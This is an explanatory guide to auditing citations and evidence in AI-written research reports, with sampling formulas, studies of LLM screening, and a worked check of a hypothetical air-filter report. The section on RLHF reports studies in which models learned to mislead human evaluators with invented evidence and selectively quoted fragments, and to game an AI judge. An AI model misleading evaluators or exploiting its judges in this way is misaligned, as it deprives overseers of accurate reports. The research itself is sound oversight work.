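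Even when researchers agree on a result, they can interpret it differently. Hemilä and Chalker's *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine* (2022) states that later trials supported Pauling's conclusions. Regular vitamin C shortened adults' colds by 7.7%, or about nine hours of a five-day cold. Five small trials also found that it halved the number of colds among people under heavy physical stress. But Pauling had claimed that it prevented colds, and Hemilä and Chalker's own pooled result from 11,306 participants shows no such effect in the general population.

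Many reviews are poor. Two recent meta-analyses of vitamin C and colds were retracted, one of them for a fundamental error in the calculations. In a 2016 article on the "mass production" of reviews, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis counted 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants for depression between 2007 and 2014. That duplication is easy to confirm, but his estimate that only about 3% of all meta-analyses were both sound and clinically useful is a rough personal guess. Neither the label "systematic review" nor following PRISMA guarantees quality, since a reviewer can follow PRISMA by openly reporting a bad search.

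### Whether a faster review gives the same answer

A full review is slow. Borah and colleagues (2017) found that 195 reviews registered in PROSPERO took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication. Rapid reviews save time by searching fewer databases or having one person screen the studies.

Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2018) tested the first shortcut on 60 Cochrane reviews. They worked out which studies a shorter search would have missed and asked the original reviewers whether losing those studies would have changed their conclusions. When the shorter search covered one large database plus either a second database or a check of reference lists, about 2% of the conclusions would have reversed. More often, the reviewers would have kept their conclusion with less confidence. So a rapid review seems a reasonable way to learn which direction the evidence points. It is a weaker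 basis for decisions that depend on the size of an effect or on a rare harm, where one missing study can matter a lot.

This test changed only the search. Gartlehner's experiment showed that single screening also misses studies, and a review that takes several shortcuts may miss more than either result suggests.

### What to ask of an AI research agent

An AI agent that searches the web and writes a report does something like a rapid review, usually without a protocol. Its user can't expect the year of work that a systematic review can take, but can ask for some of the records that such a review keeps.

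The most useful record of an AI agent's search is a log of every query, the date, the database or search engine, the results returned and the pages opened. The software should save this log as the agent works, because a model that writes the account afterwards may describe a search it never made. The log can also show that a search was one-sided when this isn't clear from the report. If an agent looking into a sleep remedy searched only for its "benefits", the absence of negative trials from its report is little evidence that none exist.

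The user can also ask the agent to write down its inclusion rules before it searches, and then to list the relevant sources it rejected, with a reason for each. The user can quickly check a few of those reasons against the sources. A vague reason such as "low quality" is a warning sign if the agent accepted similar studies with the opposite result.

A second search helps most when whoever makes it has not seen the first answer. The overlap even gives a rough estimate of what both searches missed. If one finds n₁ relevant studies, the other finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

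N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If the first search finds 20 studies, the second finds 15, and 10 appear in both, the estimated total is 30. The two searches found 25 different studies between them, so about five may still be missing. The formula assumes that the searches are independent. If two language models both tend to return famous papers, their results will overlap too much and make the set of studies found look more complete than it is. A librarian's search, or one in a trial registry, is a better second search than another run of the same model.

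Language models have performed very unevenly in tests of these tasks. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark and colleagues, 2025) collected earlier experiments. In the median experiment on searching, the models missed 91% of the relevant studies. They wrongly excluded a median of 28% of relevant studies during screening and made mistakes in 14% of the data they extracted. Developers have since replaced those models, and many current systems can search databases directly, so the figure for searching is probably out of date.

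How well a model screens abstracts depends heavily on its instructions. In a study by Cao and colleagues in *Annals of Internal Medicine* (2025), GPT-4 identified only 49% of the relevant abstracts when given simple prompts. With carefully developed prompts, it identified 97.7% and correctly rejected 85.2% of the irrelevant ones. At those rates, screening 5,000 abstracts, 100 of them relevant, would lose about two relevant studies and pass about 725 irrelevant ones to the next stage. This balance is good for a first screening, because people can remove irrelevant studies later but won't see the ones the model discarded.

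The same group's *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), a preprint, describes a more ambitious system, otto-SR. It found 96.7% of the relevant studies during screening, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers, and extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7%. The researchers used it to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. It found eligible studies that the original reviewers had probably missed, and the new results changed the statistical significance of findings in three reviews.

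These results are impressive, but the human pairs missed 18% of the studies, six times the share missed in Gartlehner's experiment. The tasks differed because Gartlehner tested only abstracts, but the size of the machine's advantage still depends on which people it is compared with. Independent teams would need to repeat the comparison on reviews that the developers did not choose.

Cochrane and three other organisations that produce reviews have endorsed guidance called RAISE, for Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis. Under this guidance, reviewers may use AI if they can show that it does not weaken the review's methods, and they remain responsible for the result. They must also report when AI makes or suggests a judgement, such as excluding a study. Similarly, someone reading an AI agent's report should know which exclusions a person checked.

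## How evidence failures of AI systems differ from human ones

Scholars, volunteers and lawyers developed the checks in the previous sections to catch other people's errors. How well the checks work on AI systems depends partly on whether the systems fail in the same ways as people. People who study citations disagree about whether they do.

Samsonau, who wrote the manuscript checker sciwrite-lint, thinks the failures are mostly old ones. Authors copied references and misreported sources long before language models, and he writes that generative AI "amplifies these same patterns at machine scale". He thinks the core failure is still that authors cite works they have neither read nor checked. Xu and colleagues accept that human authors sometimes cited nonexistent works, but attribute this to carelessness. They call language models' systematic invention of references "a fundamentally different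 phenomenon".

Xu and colleagues' view fits invented references and quotations. A phantom reference made by people usually starts in one place, such as Elsevier's formatting example, and spreads by copying. A language model can invent a new one for every user. It also makes mistakes that people rarely make. Samsonau reports that models often combine details from several papers, so that an entry's DOI leads to one paper and its preprint number to another.

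Samsonau's view fits most of the other failures. A model that has seen only a paper's abstract may fill in plausible details about the rest. Similarly, many authors who cited critiques of the Hawthorne effect had apparently read only the titles. Models also prefer famous papers, as people do. The gradual changes in the lichen figure resemble the results of an experiment Samsonau cites, in which models edited long documents over repeated rounds. Leading models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, corrupted 25% of the content on average.

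Invented references are the newest kind of failure and one of the easiest to catch, because a search exposes most of them. Xu and colleagues describe them as "indistinguishable from authentic ones", but this is true only of their appearance.

### No motive to infer and no licence to lose

When all of a human author's errors favour the same side, a reader may reasonably suspect bias. The same pattern in an AI system's answer could come from its training, the wording of the question or the pages its search returned. The reader still has reason to distrust the answer, but little basis for inferring a motive. Questioning the system doesn't help much either. Jonah Lehrer's admission was good evidence because he knew what he had done with the Dylan quotations, but ChatGPT's assurance that its invented cases were real gave no reason to believe they existed.

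Courts have fined and reprimanded lawyers for false citations, but a model has no licence or career to lose. Its developer can lose customers, and the person who signs the document can lose much more, so penalties still work if they give both a reason to check. They work less well when nobody knows that an author used AI. Samsonau cites a study of four high-performance computing conferences that required authors to disclose AI use, and reports that no author complied.

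A model's record also goes out of date when the developer replaces the model. While the model is in use, however, researchers can measure its reliability far more thoroughly than a scholar's. Xu and colleagues had 13 models write 375,440 references for one test, a sample no editor could ask of a prospective author.

### More references than anyone can read

Peer review relies on a paper taking much longer to write than to read. Even before chatbots, reviewers could not check every source. Samsonau cites a count in which the average reference list grew from 29 entries in 2003 to 45 in 2019, and estimates that a careful reviewer reads at most a handful of the cited works in full.

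AI systems make this worse because they produce references almost instantly. Sixteen people spent a month checking Xu and colleagues' 2,530 flagged references, an average of about eight each per working day if they did nothing else. These references were probably harder to check than most, since the software had already failed to match them.

Software can recover some of the lost time. Samsonau's program takes up to 30 minutes to check a typical paper with 50 references on one consumer graphics card, and repeat checks take a few minutes. An author can run it again after each revision, which is useful if a model has been editing the draft. But the program raises many false alarms, which a person still has to review.

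### When a second opinion repeats the first

A second checker helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Suppose two checkers each miss a share q of unsupported claims, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 5.5%. If they always miss the same errors, it is 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. Two human reviewers may also share blind spots, but two copies of one model are likely to share many more because they have the same training.

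Evidence about how far models share errors is limited. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) compared leading models as judges of debates and found that they often agreed strongly, partly because they came from the same family and had similar training data. Accuracy estimates based on their consensus did not reliably match the official scores. Even models from different companies may have learned from many of the same web pages.

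Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested what happens when AI judges discuss a question. In some panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers used instructions to give some copies a true belief about the topic and others a false one. During discussion, copies in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for the majority. Minority copies gave up right answers more often (25.8%) than they corrected wrong ones (17.7%).

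Discussion raised the accuracy of a mixed panel of seven judges, drawn from several models, from 58% to 64%. The accuracy of seven copies of the same model fell from 51% to 48%, a drop small enough to be chance. The researchers also gave the mixed judges different personas, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference. Because the researchers planted the false beliefs, the experiment is better evidence of how copies influence one another than of how often they share an error.

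Identical citation errors are also weaker evidence of copying when writers may have used AI. When 78 references to one physics paper contained the same misprint, copying was by far the most likely explanation. Samsonau notes that Xu and colleagues found one invented citation in 16 papers. Those papers' authors may have copied it from one another, or the same model may have generated it for several of them separately.

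### Training that rewards what convinces people

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. If raters sometimes approve of wrong answers, this training can reinforce whatever made those answers convincing.

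Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program the model had written was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. None of the participants knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

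The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which roughly matched what the students checked.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people approved | People's overall error rate |
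|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% before RLHF, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

Evaluators approved more answers overall after RLHF, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they hadn't become lazier.

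The model also invented evidence before RLHF, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, evaluators found its inventions more convincing. The model also selected genuine fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so the error was hard to catch even for people who looked them up. Its arguments became more consistent, whereas before RLHF it might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other. Its incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

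No one had instructed the model to mislead people. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading habits that arise unintentionally.

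In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and found that the software had cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could judge only how persuasive the model's arguments sounded. The model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers.

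Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second row of the table with the full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy barely improved, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the models for the other two rows. About a third of the programming problems had also been too long for the model's input, which might have affected the programming result.

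Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators often can't check a long source. This is true of many evaluators, but the 2024 paper did not mention the limits and presented its training as standard practice. Participants did approve more wrong answers, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to mislead evaluators when neither it nor the reward model has the evidence. It is weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say that training on users' feedback has already had this effect in commercial systems.

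Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar effect when no passages were missing from what the judge saw. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model, which saw both the question and the solution, judged its answer correct. As training continued, the judge approved more answers even though fewer were right. This is better evidence that training can lead a model to exploit a judge's weaknesses, but the judge was a model, not a person, and the solutions cited no sources. Researchers would still need to repeat the human study with properly trained models to learn how far today's systems mislead people with selected quotations.

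### What an evaluator can ask of a machine

Evidence from an AI system is in some ways easier to check than a scholar's. The system can answer the same question again in a fresh session, whereas a scholar rewriting a review would remember the first attempt. The evaluator can therefore change one thing at a time, such as removing a hint about the preferred answer, and see whether the evidence changes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges this way by swapping the order of two answers. Some judges changed their verdicts, so they had not decided on the arguments alone.

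Repeating a judgement helps most against random mistakes. When Khan and colleagues had an AI judge evaluate each debate three times and took the majority verdict, its accuracy rose by about four percentage points, and more votes did not raise it further. When the judge had read advice from only one adviser, repeating the judgement made it slightly less accurate, probably because it tended to make the same mistake each time it read the same misleading advice.

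Rerunning a check also requires the same model, and companies withdraw old ones. Samsonau's program uses models that run on the author's own computer, so anyone who keeps the files can repeat a check years later.

Logs may be a bigger advantage, because an evaluator can use them to check whether an AI agent opened a source it cited. Simkin and Roychowdhury, by contrast, had to estimate from misprints how many physicists had consulted a paper they cited. If the agent never opened the source, the citation must have come from the model's training or from another page, and needs closer checking. Even a log showing that the agent opened the source doesn't prove that the model understood it or based its answer on it.

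An evaluator can also ask a model for the best argument against its own answer. The model will write one in seconds, but it may invent objections if there are no good ones. Few human authors will do this on request, although lawyers have to disclose binding rulings against their clients.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how much a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic model could agree or disagree with the solution, and the weaker model then judged it. In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, the judge scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher with the critic than with the first model alone. The judges approved fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.

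The critic did not help in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that an objection helps little if the judge doesn't check it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may be enough.

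### Debate as a replacement for the opposing lawyer

Khan and colleagues had two copies of a model argue before a judge for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The copies could read the story, but the judge could not. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, and the researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

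| What the judge had | AI judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

An opponent is useful here because a verified quotation can still mislead. The judges could not read the next sentence of the story, but the other debater could quote it. With only one adviser, nobody had an incentive to do so. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of the human judges' mistakes and found that judges who heard one adviser most often went wrong because they failed to get the important quotations from an adviser defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many errors in an earlier experiment also arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

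The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win approval. This made the AI judge more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser, because advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones.

The judge's accuracy fell without verified quotations, because a debater could then invent events in a story that the judge had not read. Accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote, not argue. AI judges sometimes believed quotations that the software had not verified, even though verified ones were marked. When human judges made mistakes after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

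The single-adviser baseline is weak in one respect, because few real assistants argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites criticism of this baseline, and Elasky and colleagues avoided the problem by letting the first model defend its own answer. They also note that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the source, which suggests that debaters help partly by finding the relevant passage. A judge in court, by contrast, can open the cited case and check what either lawyer says about it.

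Later experiments with people found smaller gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%. Carro and colleagues tested less familiar scientific topics and chose participants so that about half began with a false belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. A single adviser made no significant difference. The participants had no source text or verified quotations, which may be one reason they did worse than Khan and colleagues' judges. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but letting them discuss the question added nothing.

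Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may be due to chance. Newer models have replaced both.

Kenton and colleagues used debate during training by adding a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected an answer. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded only correct answers. But in early trials the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length, because the judge favoured longer arguments. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also left less room for a careful explanation. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic persuaded the judge with spurious objections, although the trained model's answers became more accurate.

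In many of these debates, the same model argued both sides. Two such debaters may share a false belief that neither challenges, whereas opposing lawyers have at least studied and worked separately. Khan and colleagues also warn that their debaters' earlier training had inclined them towards honesty, so debate might work less well with models that try to deceive.

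## Checking a report written by an AI system

Suppose a town council asks an AI agent whether to put air filters in its primary schools. The agent's report has 200 citations and concludes that filters would cut pupils' sickness absence by a fifth and pay for themselves in three years. An evaluator has eight hours to find out whether the council can rely on the report. The report is hypothetical, and its error rates and the times in this table are assumptions.

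| Step | Citations | Time | Sign of failure | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the citations the conclusion depends on | 8 | 30 min | Part of the conclusion has no evidence behind it | Ask for the evidence, or treat that part as opinion |
| Run the mechanical checks | 200 | 1 hour | Missing source, altered quotation, retraction or overruling | Confirm by hand, then recheck every claim that used the source |
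| Read the marked citations in full | 8 | 2 h 40 min | Different people, outcome or certainty, or no data | Narrow or withdraw the conclusion |
| Search for omitted evidence | None | 50 min | A comparable study with a different result | Weigh it against the report's evidence |
| Read a random sample of the rest | 36 | 3 hours | More serious errors than a limit set beforehand | Enlarge the sample or return the report |

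People who check everything need much longer. A fact-checker at the American newsroom Wisconsin Watch typically spends 8 to 12 hours with the reporter on a single story, according to *We take facts seriously at the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism* (Lombardo, 2016). American law journals have students check every footnote before publication. *Citation Frustrations — and Solutions* (Dickerson, 2000) gives a rule of thumb of ten footnotes a day. At that rate, one student, who also has classes to attend, would need 20 days to check 200 footnotes.

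Full checking finds many errors. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* employs about 70 people to check its articles. Janssen reports in *Organizing the newsroom for better and accurate investigative reporting* that a 2008 thesis counted 1,153 corrections in one issue. These included 449 mistakes and 400 imprecise passages, not counting spelling and style. Even so, the magazine revealed in 2018 that one of its reporters, Claas Relotius, had invented people and quotations in articles that its checkers had passed.

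### Start from the conclusion

Samsonau argues that a citation is justified only if removing it would weaken the argument. His manuscript checker gives citations used as evidence a weight of 1.0 and those that only provide background a weight of 0.2. The evaluator can apply the same test by covering up a citation and asking whether the council would still have reason to buy the filters. Most of the report's 200 citations fail because they support background remarks, such as how colds spread.

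Seven citations pass. Three support the claim about absence, and the others give the town's current absence rate, the price of the filters, their electricity use and how long they last. The evaluator adds an eighth, for a statement that the filters give off no harmful ozone. The savings don't depend on that statement, but children could be hurt if it is wrong. Some fact-checkers also choose claims by the harm they could do. *Fact-checking what matters* (2026) describes a model for doing this, which fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying out since 2024.

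A program can suggest which citations to mark. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a language model selects the most important statements that rely on citations, one for every 10,000 characters of a paper and at most ten. After other parts of the program have checked those, the model selects up to three more that look suspicious. The limit of ten is meant to control the cost, so it isn't an estimate of how many citations a conclusion depends on. The evaluator, who knows what the council has to decide, should at least compare the program's list with their own.

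An evaluator with only half an hour should check the two or three citations that matter most. Digiday reports that *Der Spiegel*'s checkers, when they have about 30 minutes before an online article appears, instead give priority to dates, names, quotations and the trustworthiness of sources. That makes sense when editors already trust the reporter's main argument, but the council does not yet have a reason to trust the agent's.

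### Run the mechanical checks on everything

Software can check whether sources exist, whether quotations match, and whether a journal has retracted a paper or a court has overruled a case. These checks take little human time, so they should cover every citation rather than a sample. They should come before the reading, because an evaluator could otherwise waste 20 minutes looking for an article that doesn't exist.

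Janse van Rensburg (2025), in *AI-Powered Citation Auditing*, used an AI agent to check the 916 references of a doctoral thesis in 90 minutes, or about six seconds each. The agent could not verify about 100 (8.3%) of the 1,212 references in 24 published papers. But Janse van Rensburg lists at most 30 faults, some of them only wrong years, so most of the unverified references were probably genuine.

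Janse van Rensburg suggests that a person should review any thesis in which more than 10% of the references can't be verified. At least three of the 24 published papers would have exceeded that threshold. Exceeding it is a reasonable signal to check a report more closely, but not a reason to reject it.

Links to web pages need a slightly different check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a program that sorts links into live, dead, probably invented and unknown. If a page is gone, the program classes the link as dead when the Internet Archive has a copy and as probably invented when it doesn't. The program left between 10% and 20% of links as unknown, often because a website blocked it. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% worked or were merely blocked. If 30 of the council report's links are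 unknown, opening them by hand at two minutes each takes an hour, which is the figure in the table.

When a quotation doesn't match its source, Dickerson advises searching an electronic copy and then having an editor ask the author. An evaluator can ask the AI system for the page number, but should use the answer only to decide where to look. If the evaluator still can't find the words, they should remove the quotation and any claim that has no other support.

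### Read the marked citations in full

For each of the eight marked citations, the evaluator opens the source, reads the passage in context and follows any further citations back to the data. Twenty minutes is enough for a short article but not for a long legal opinion. As with the opioid letter, it helps to list the people, setting and outcome in the claim beside those in the source.

Suppose two of the three sources on absence turn out to be news articles about the third, a trial in 12 schools. The trial found that absence fell by a fifth among children with asthma, and it gave no results for other pupils. The report therefore has one set of data, although it seemed to have three, and its conclusion covers children whom nobody studied. The evaluator can stop here and return the report, because nothing found by checking the other 192 citations could fix the conclusion. The trial might still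 support a narrower claim about children with asthma.

If all eight citations prove accurate, the evaluator looks for what the report left out. Under *Der Spiegel*'s guidelines, checkers should use sources other than the author's and, if possible, more accurate ones. The evaluator could search for trials of classroom filters that found no change in absence, then check whether the agent's search log contains any such query. A fifty-minute search can find a well-known trial, but finding none is weak evidence that none exists.

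### Sample the rest

If a share p of a report's citations are seriously wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 8% of a report's citations contain serious errors, or 16 in 200, a sample of 10 will include at least one of them 57% of the time, and a sample of 36 will do so 95% of the time. The formula slightly understates these chances for a report this short. The 8% rate matches the average for major errors in medical articles, but the true rate for an AI report could be much higher or lower.

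The formula also assumes that the evaluator recognises every serious error in the sample. If they notice only half, the chance with 36 citations falls to 77%. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write medical notes, cites a company's finding that unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of such notes, while the company's automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4%. The company had an interest in that result, and some of the extra errors may have been false alarms, but people can clearly miss many errors.

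Finding no errors in a small sample does not rule out errors in the rest of the report. If all 10 citations in a sample are sound, the error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If all 36 in a larger sample are sound, it could be as high as 8%. In *One note in three*, a clinician confirmed all 12 reported errors in one sample of the study's findings, but the confidence interval for the share of reported errors that were real ran from 76% to 100%.

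Five minutes per citation is a guess, and measured times vary widely. In *AgentHop* (2026), people checking test questions about scientific papers took a median of 88 seconds per question, using a sheet prepared by a language model, and individual reviewers' medians ranged from 56 to 211 seconds. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, measured 31 seconds per claim when an AI summary cited whole passages, 14 when it cited exact stretches of text, and 9 when each stretch was tied to a single claim. These times are short because the material was already in front of the reader. An evaluator who has to find a source and read around the passage will need longer.

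Grouping the sampled citations by source saves time, because the checker needs to open each document only once. The assessors in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), an evaluation of AI-written reports, worked through sentences grouped by cited document and judged each sentence fully supported, partially supported or not supported.

### What clustered errors do to a sample

Errors in an AI report may well come in clusters. If the system divides its work among several agents, as the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied do, one bad summary can affect a whole section.

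Suppose the council report has ten sections with 20 citations each, and all 16 serious errors are in one section. An evaluator who picks a section at random and reads all its citations has only a 10% chance of finding any errors. If the evaluator draws 20 citations at random from the whole report, the chance is 81%, the same as if the errors were evenly spread. Clustering therefore matters little when citations are drawn individually from the whole report, but it can make a sample from one part of the report very misleading.

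LessWrong's *Epistemic Spot Check* describes a method in which a reader checks a few claims from a book and takes many mistakes as a sign of more to come. An earlier wording specified claims from the beginning of the book. The blogger Elizabeth, who created the method, calls it a way to rule out obviously bad works before spending much time on them, not a complete check of correctness. It works well for that purpose. But checking only the opening pages is a weaker test when several agents wrote the report, because a careful first section by one agent is little evidence about a later section by another.

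The evaluator should choose the sample using a rule that they can't adjust to favour easy sources. In *ATTRICITE* (2026), software turned each item's identifier and a fixed phrase into a random-looking code, sorted the items by code, and took them from the top. Anyone with the phrase can draw the same sample. If a sampled source is behind a paywall, the evaluator should record it as unchecked instead of replacing it with an easier one, because sources that are hard to open may also be the ones nobody else has checked.

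### Random or targeted sampling

An evaluator can usually find more errors per hour by checking suspicious citations, such as those behind surprising numbers or sentences much stronger than the source's title. But the evaluator can't use the error rate among these citations as the rate for the whole report.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers written by AI agents, used a method that allows both. Its researchers divided the claims into groups, sampled some groups more heavily than others, and corrected for this when estimating the total. If group h has Nₕ citations and the evaluator finds xₕ errors among the nₕ checked, the estimated number of errors in the whole report is

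E = Σ Nₕ × (xₕ / nₕ)

Suppose 50 of the remaining 192 citations look suspicious and 142 do not. The evaluator checks 20 from each group and finds four errors in the first and one in the second. Weighting each group's error rate by its size gives an estimate of 50 × 4/20 + 142 × 1/20, or about 17 errors, which is 9% of the 192. The unweighted rate, five errors in 40, is 12.5%, which is higher because the sample overrepresents suspicious citations.

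GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, explains that in newsrooms that don't check every fact, the checker may discuss with the reporter which sections to review. An evaluator can similarly ask the AI system where its evidence is weakest. The answer may help the evaluator choose what to check in the targeted part of the review, but the random part should not depend on it.

### Adding an automated support checker

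With more time, the evaluator can have a language model compare all 200 claims with their sources. Suppose 34 citations are wrong to some degree, and the model catches 80% of errors and passes 90% of sound citations. If it makes 14 of the same misreadings as the writer and passes all of those, it catches 80% of only the other 20, or 16 errors.

| | Unrelated mistakes | 14 shared misreadings |
|---|---|---|
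| Citations flagged | 44 | 33 |
| Real errors among them | 27 | 16 |
| False alarms | 17 | 17 |
| Errors missed | 7 | 18 |

If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, the checker saves a lot of work. Reading the 44 flagged citations takes under four hours and finds 27 errors, while reading 44 at random would find seven or eight. If the checker shares some of the writer's misreadings, it misses more than twice as many errors, and the report looks better because fewer citations are flagged. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a proposal for directing human attention to doubtful AI results, warns that "a claim misread the same way by every tool will look clean".

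The evaluator should therefore read a random sample of the citations that the checker passed. A sample of 20 would contain at least one error about 60% of the time in the first case and about 90% in the second, and the number of errors found gives a rough idea of how many the checker missed. *Der Spiegel* has tested a prototype that, according to the Online News Association's *Case Study*, gives each factual statement a confidence score and sends those with low scores to human checkers. Sampling the high-scoring statements too would be a useful addition, because a wrong one might otherwise never reach a person.

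An automated checker's explanation of a fault deserves less trust than its flag that a fault exists. In *GANDR* (2026), two people with legal training gave one of four labels to each of 148 statements from AI-written legal answers, without seeing the checker's verdicts. The checker chose the same label as they did only 45.8% of the time, although they often agreed that a claim lacked full support. The people gave the label "miscited" to 15 of the 35 claims that the checker had labelled that way.

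### When one bad citation is enough

A single citation error is enough to reject a conclusion that depended on that citation, as with the asthma trial. An error in a background remark only needs correcting. Rejecting a whole report for any serious error in the sample is usually too strict, as the chances for a sample of 36 show.

| Serious errors in the report | At least one in the sample | At least three in the sample |
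|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52% | 3% |
| 8% | 95% | 56% |
| 20% | Over 99% | 98% |

Rejecting every report with even one error would exclude about half of those in which only 2% of citations were seriously wrong. Few medical articles with the average rate of major errors would pass, if they had enough citations to sample. Rejecting only reports with three or more errors would accept nearly all of those with a 2% rate, but also almost half of those with an 8% rate.

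A two-stage rule avoids some of this. The evaluator could accept the report if the sample has no serious errors, draw a second sample if it has one or two, and return the report if it has three or more. Dickerson describes a similar rule for editors who check the students' work. They check one source in every ten footnotes, and one in every five if they notice problems, which for 200 footnotes means 20 sources and then 40. If the serious error rate is 8%, a sample of 20 sources would include at least one serious error 81% of the time, so the rule is quite effective for the amount of checking it requires.

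An invented source or quotation needs a different response. It would raise doubts about a human author's honesty, and so about everything else they wrote, but in an AI report it suggests that part of the text did not come from the documents the system retrieved. The mechanical checks have already tested every citation for this fault, so the evaluator can count the cases instead of guessing from one. If the evaluator finds a new kind of fault while reading, it makes sense to check the whole report for it. *ATTRICITE* did this when a sampled "passage" turned out to be an entry from a reference list, adding a check for that fault and running it on the whole collection.

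If all the errors found in a report strengthen its conclusion, that is also a good reason to spend longer searching for omitted evidence, even if none of the errors is important. If errors were as likely to weaken the conclusion as to strengthen it, five out of five would strengthen it only about 3% of the time.

The evaluator should set these limits before opening any sources, because errors are easy to forgive in a report whose conclusion seems right. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* likewise recommends that people state their conditions for accepting a result before the system starts work. Afterwards they can have the system try again, accept a fault and label it, approve a revised claim, or stop and list what is missing. The limits depend on what is at stake. A council spending a few hundred pounds could tolerate more errors than a hospital changing a treatment.

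### Record each finding so that others can repeat it

A former checker recalls in Nieman Storyboard that magazine fact-checkers used to highlight every fact in a printed article and number it to match a list of sources. Lombardo writes in *Fact checking* that every Wisconsin Watch story ends up with a folder of checking material and a version full of links. The German news agency dpa tries to divide each published fact check into the claim, the evaluation and the facts. An entry for the council report could use the same three parts and add what another person needs to repeat the check.

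| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Citation 14: "Filters cut sickness absence by a fifth" |
| Source | The trial report, publisher's version, opened on 3 March |
| Passage | Page 6: absence fell by 20% among pupils with asthma |
| Verdict | Partially supported, serious |
| Reason | The trial did not report absence for other pupils |
| How chosen | Marked because the conclusion depends on it |
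| Checked by | First reader, before seeing the software's verdict |
| Action | Conclusion returned for narrowing |

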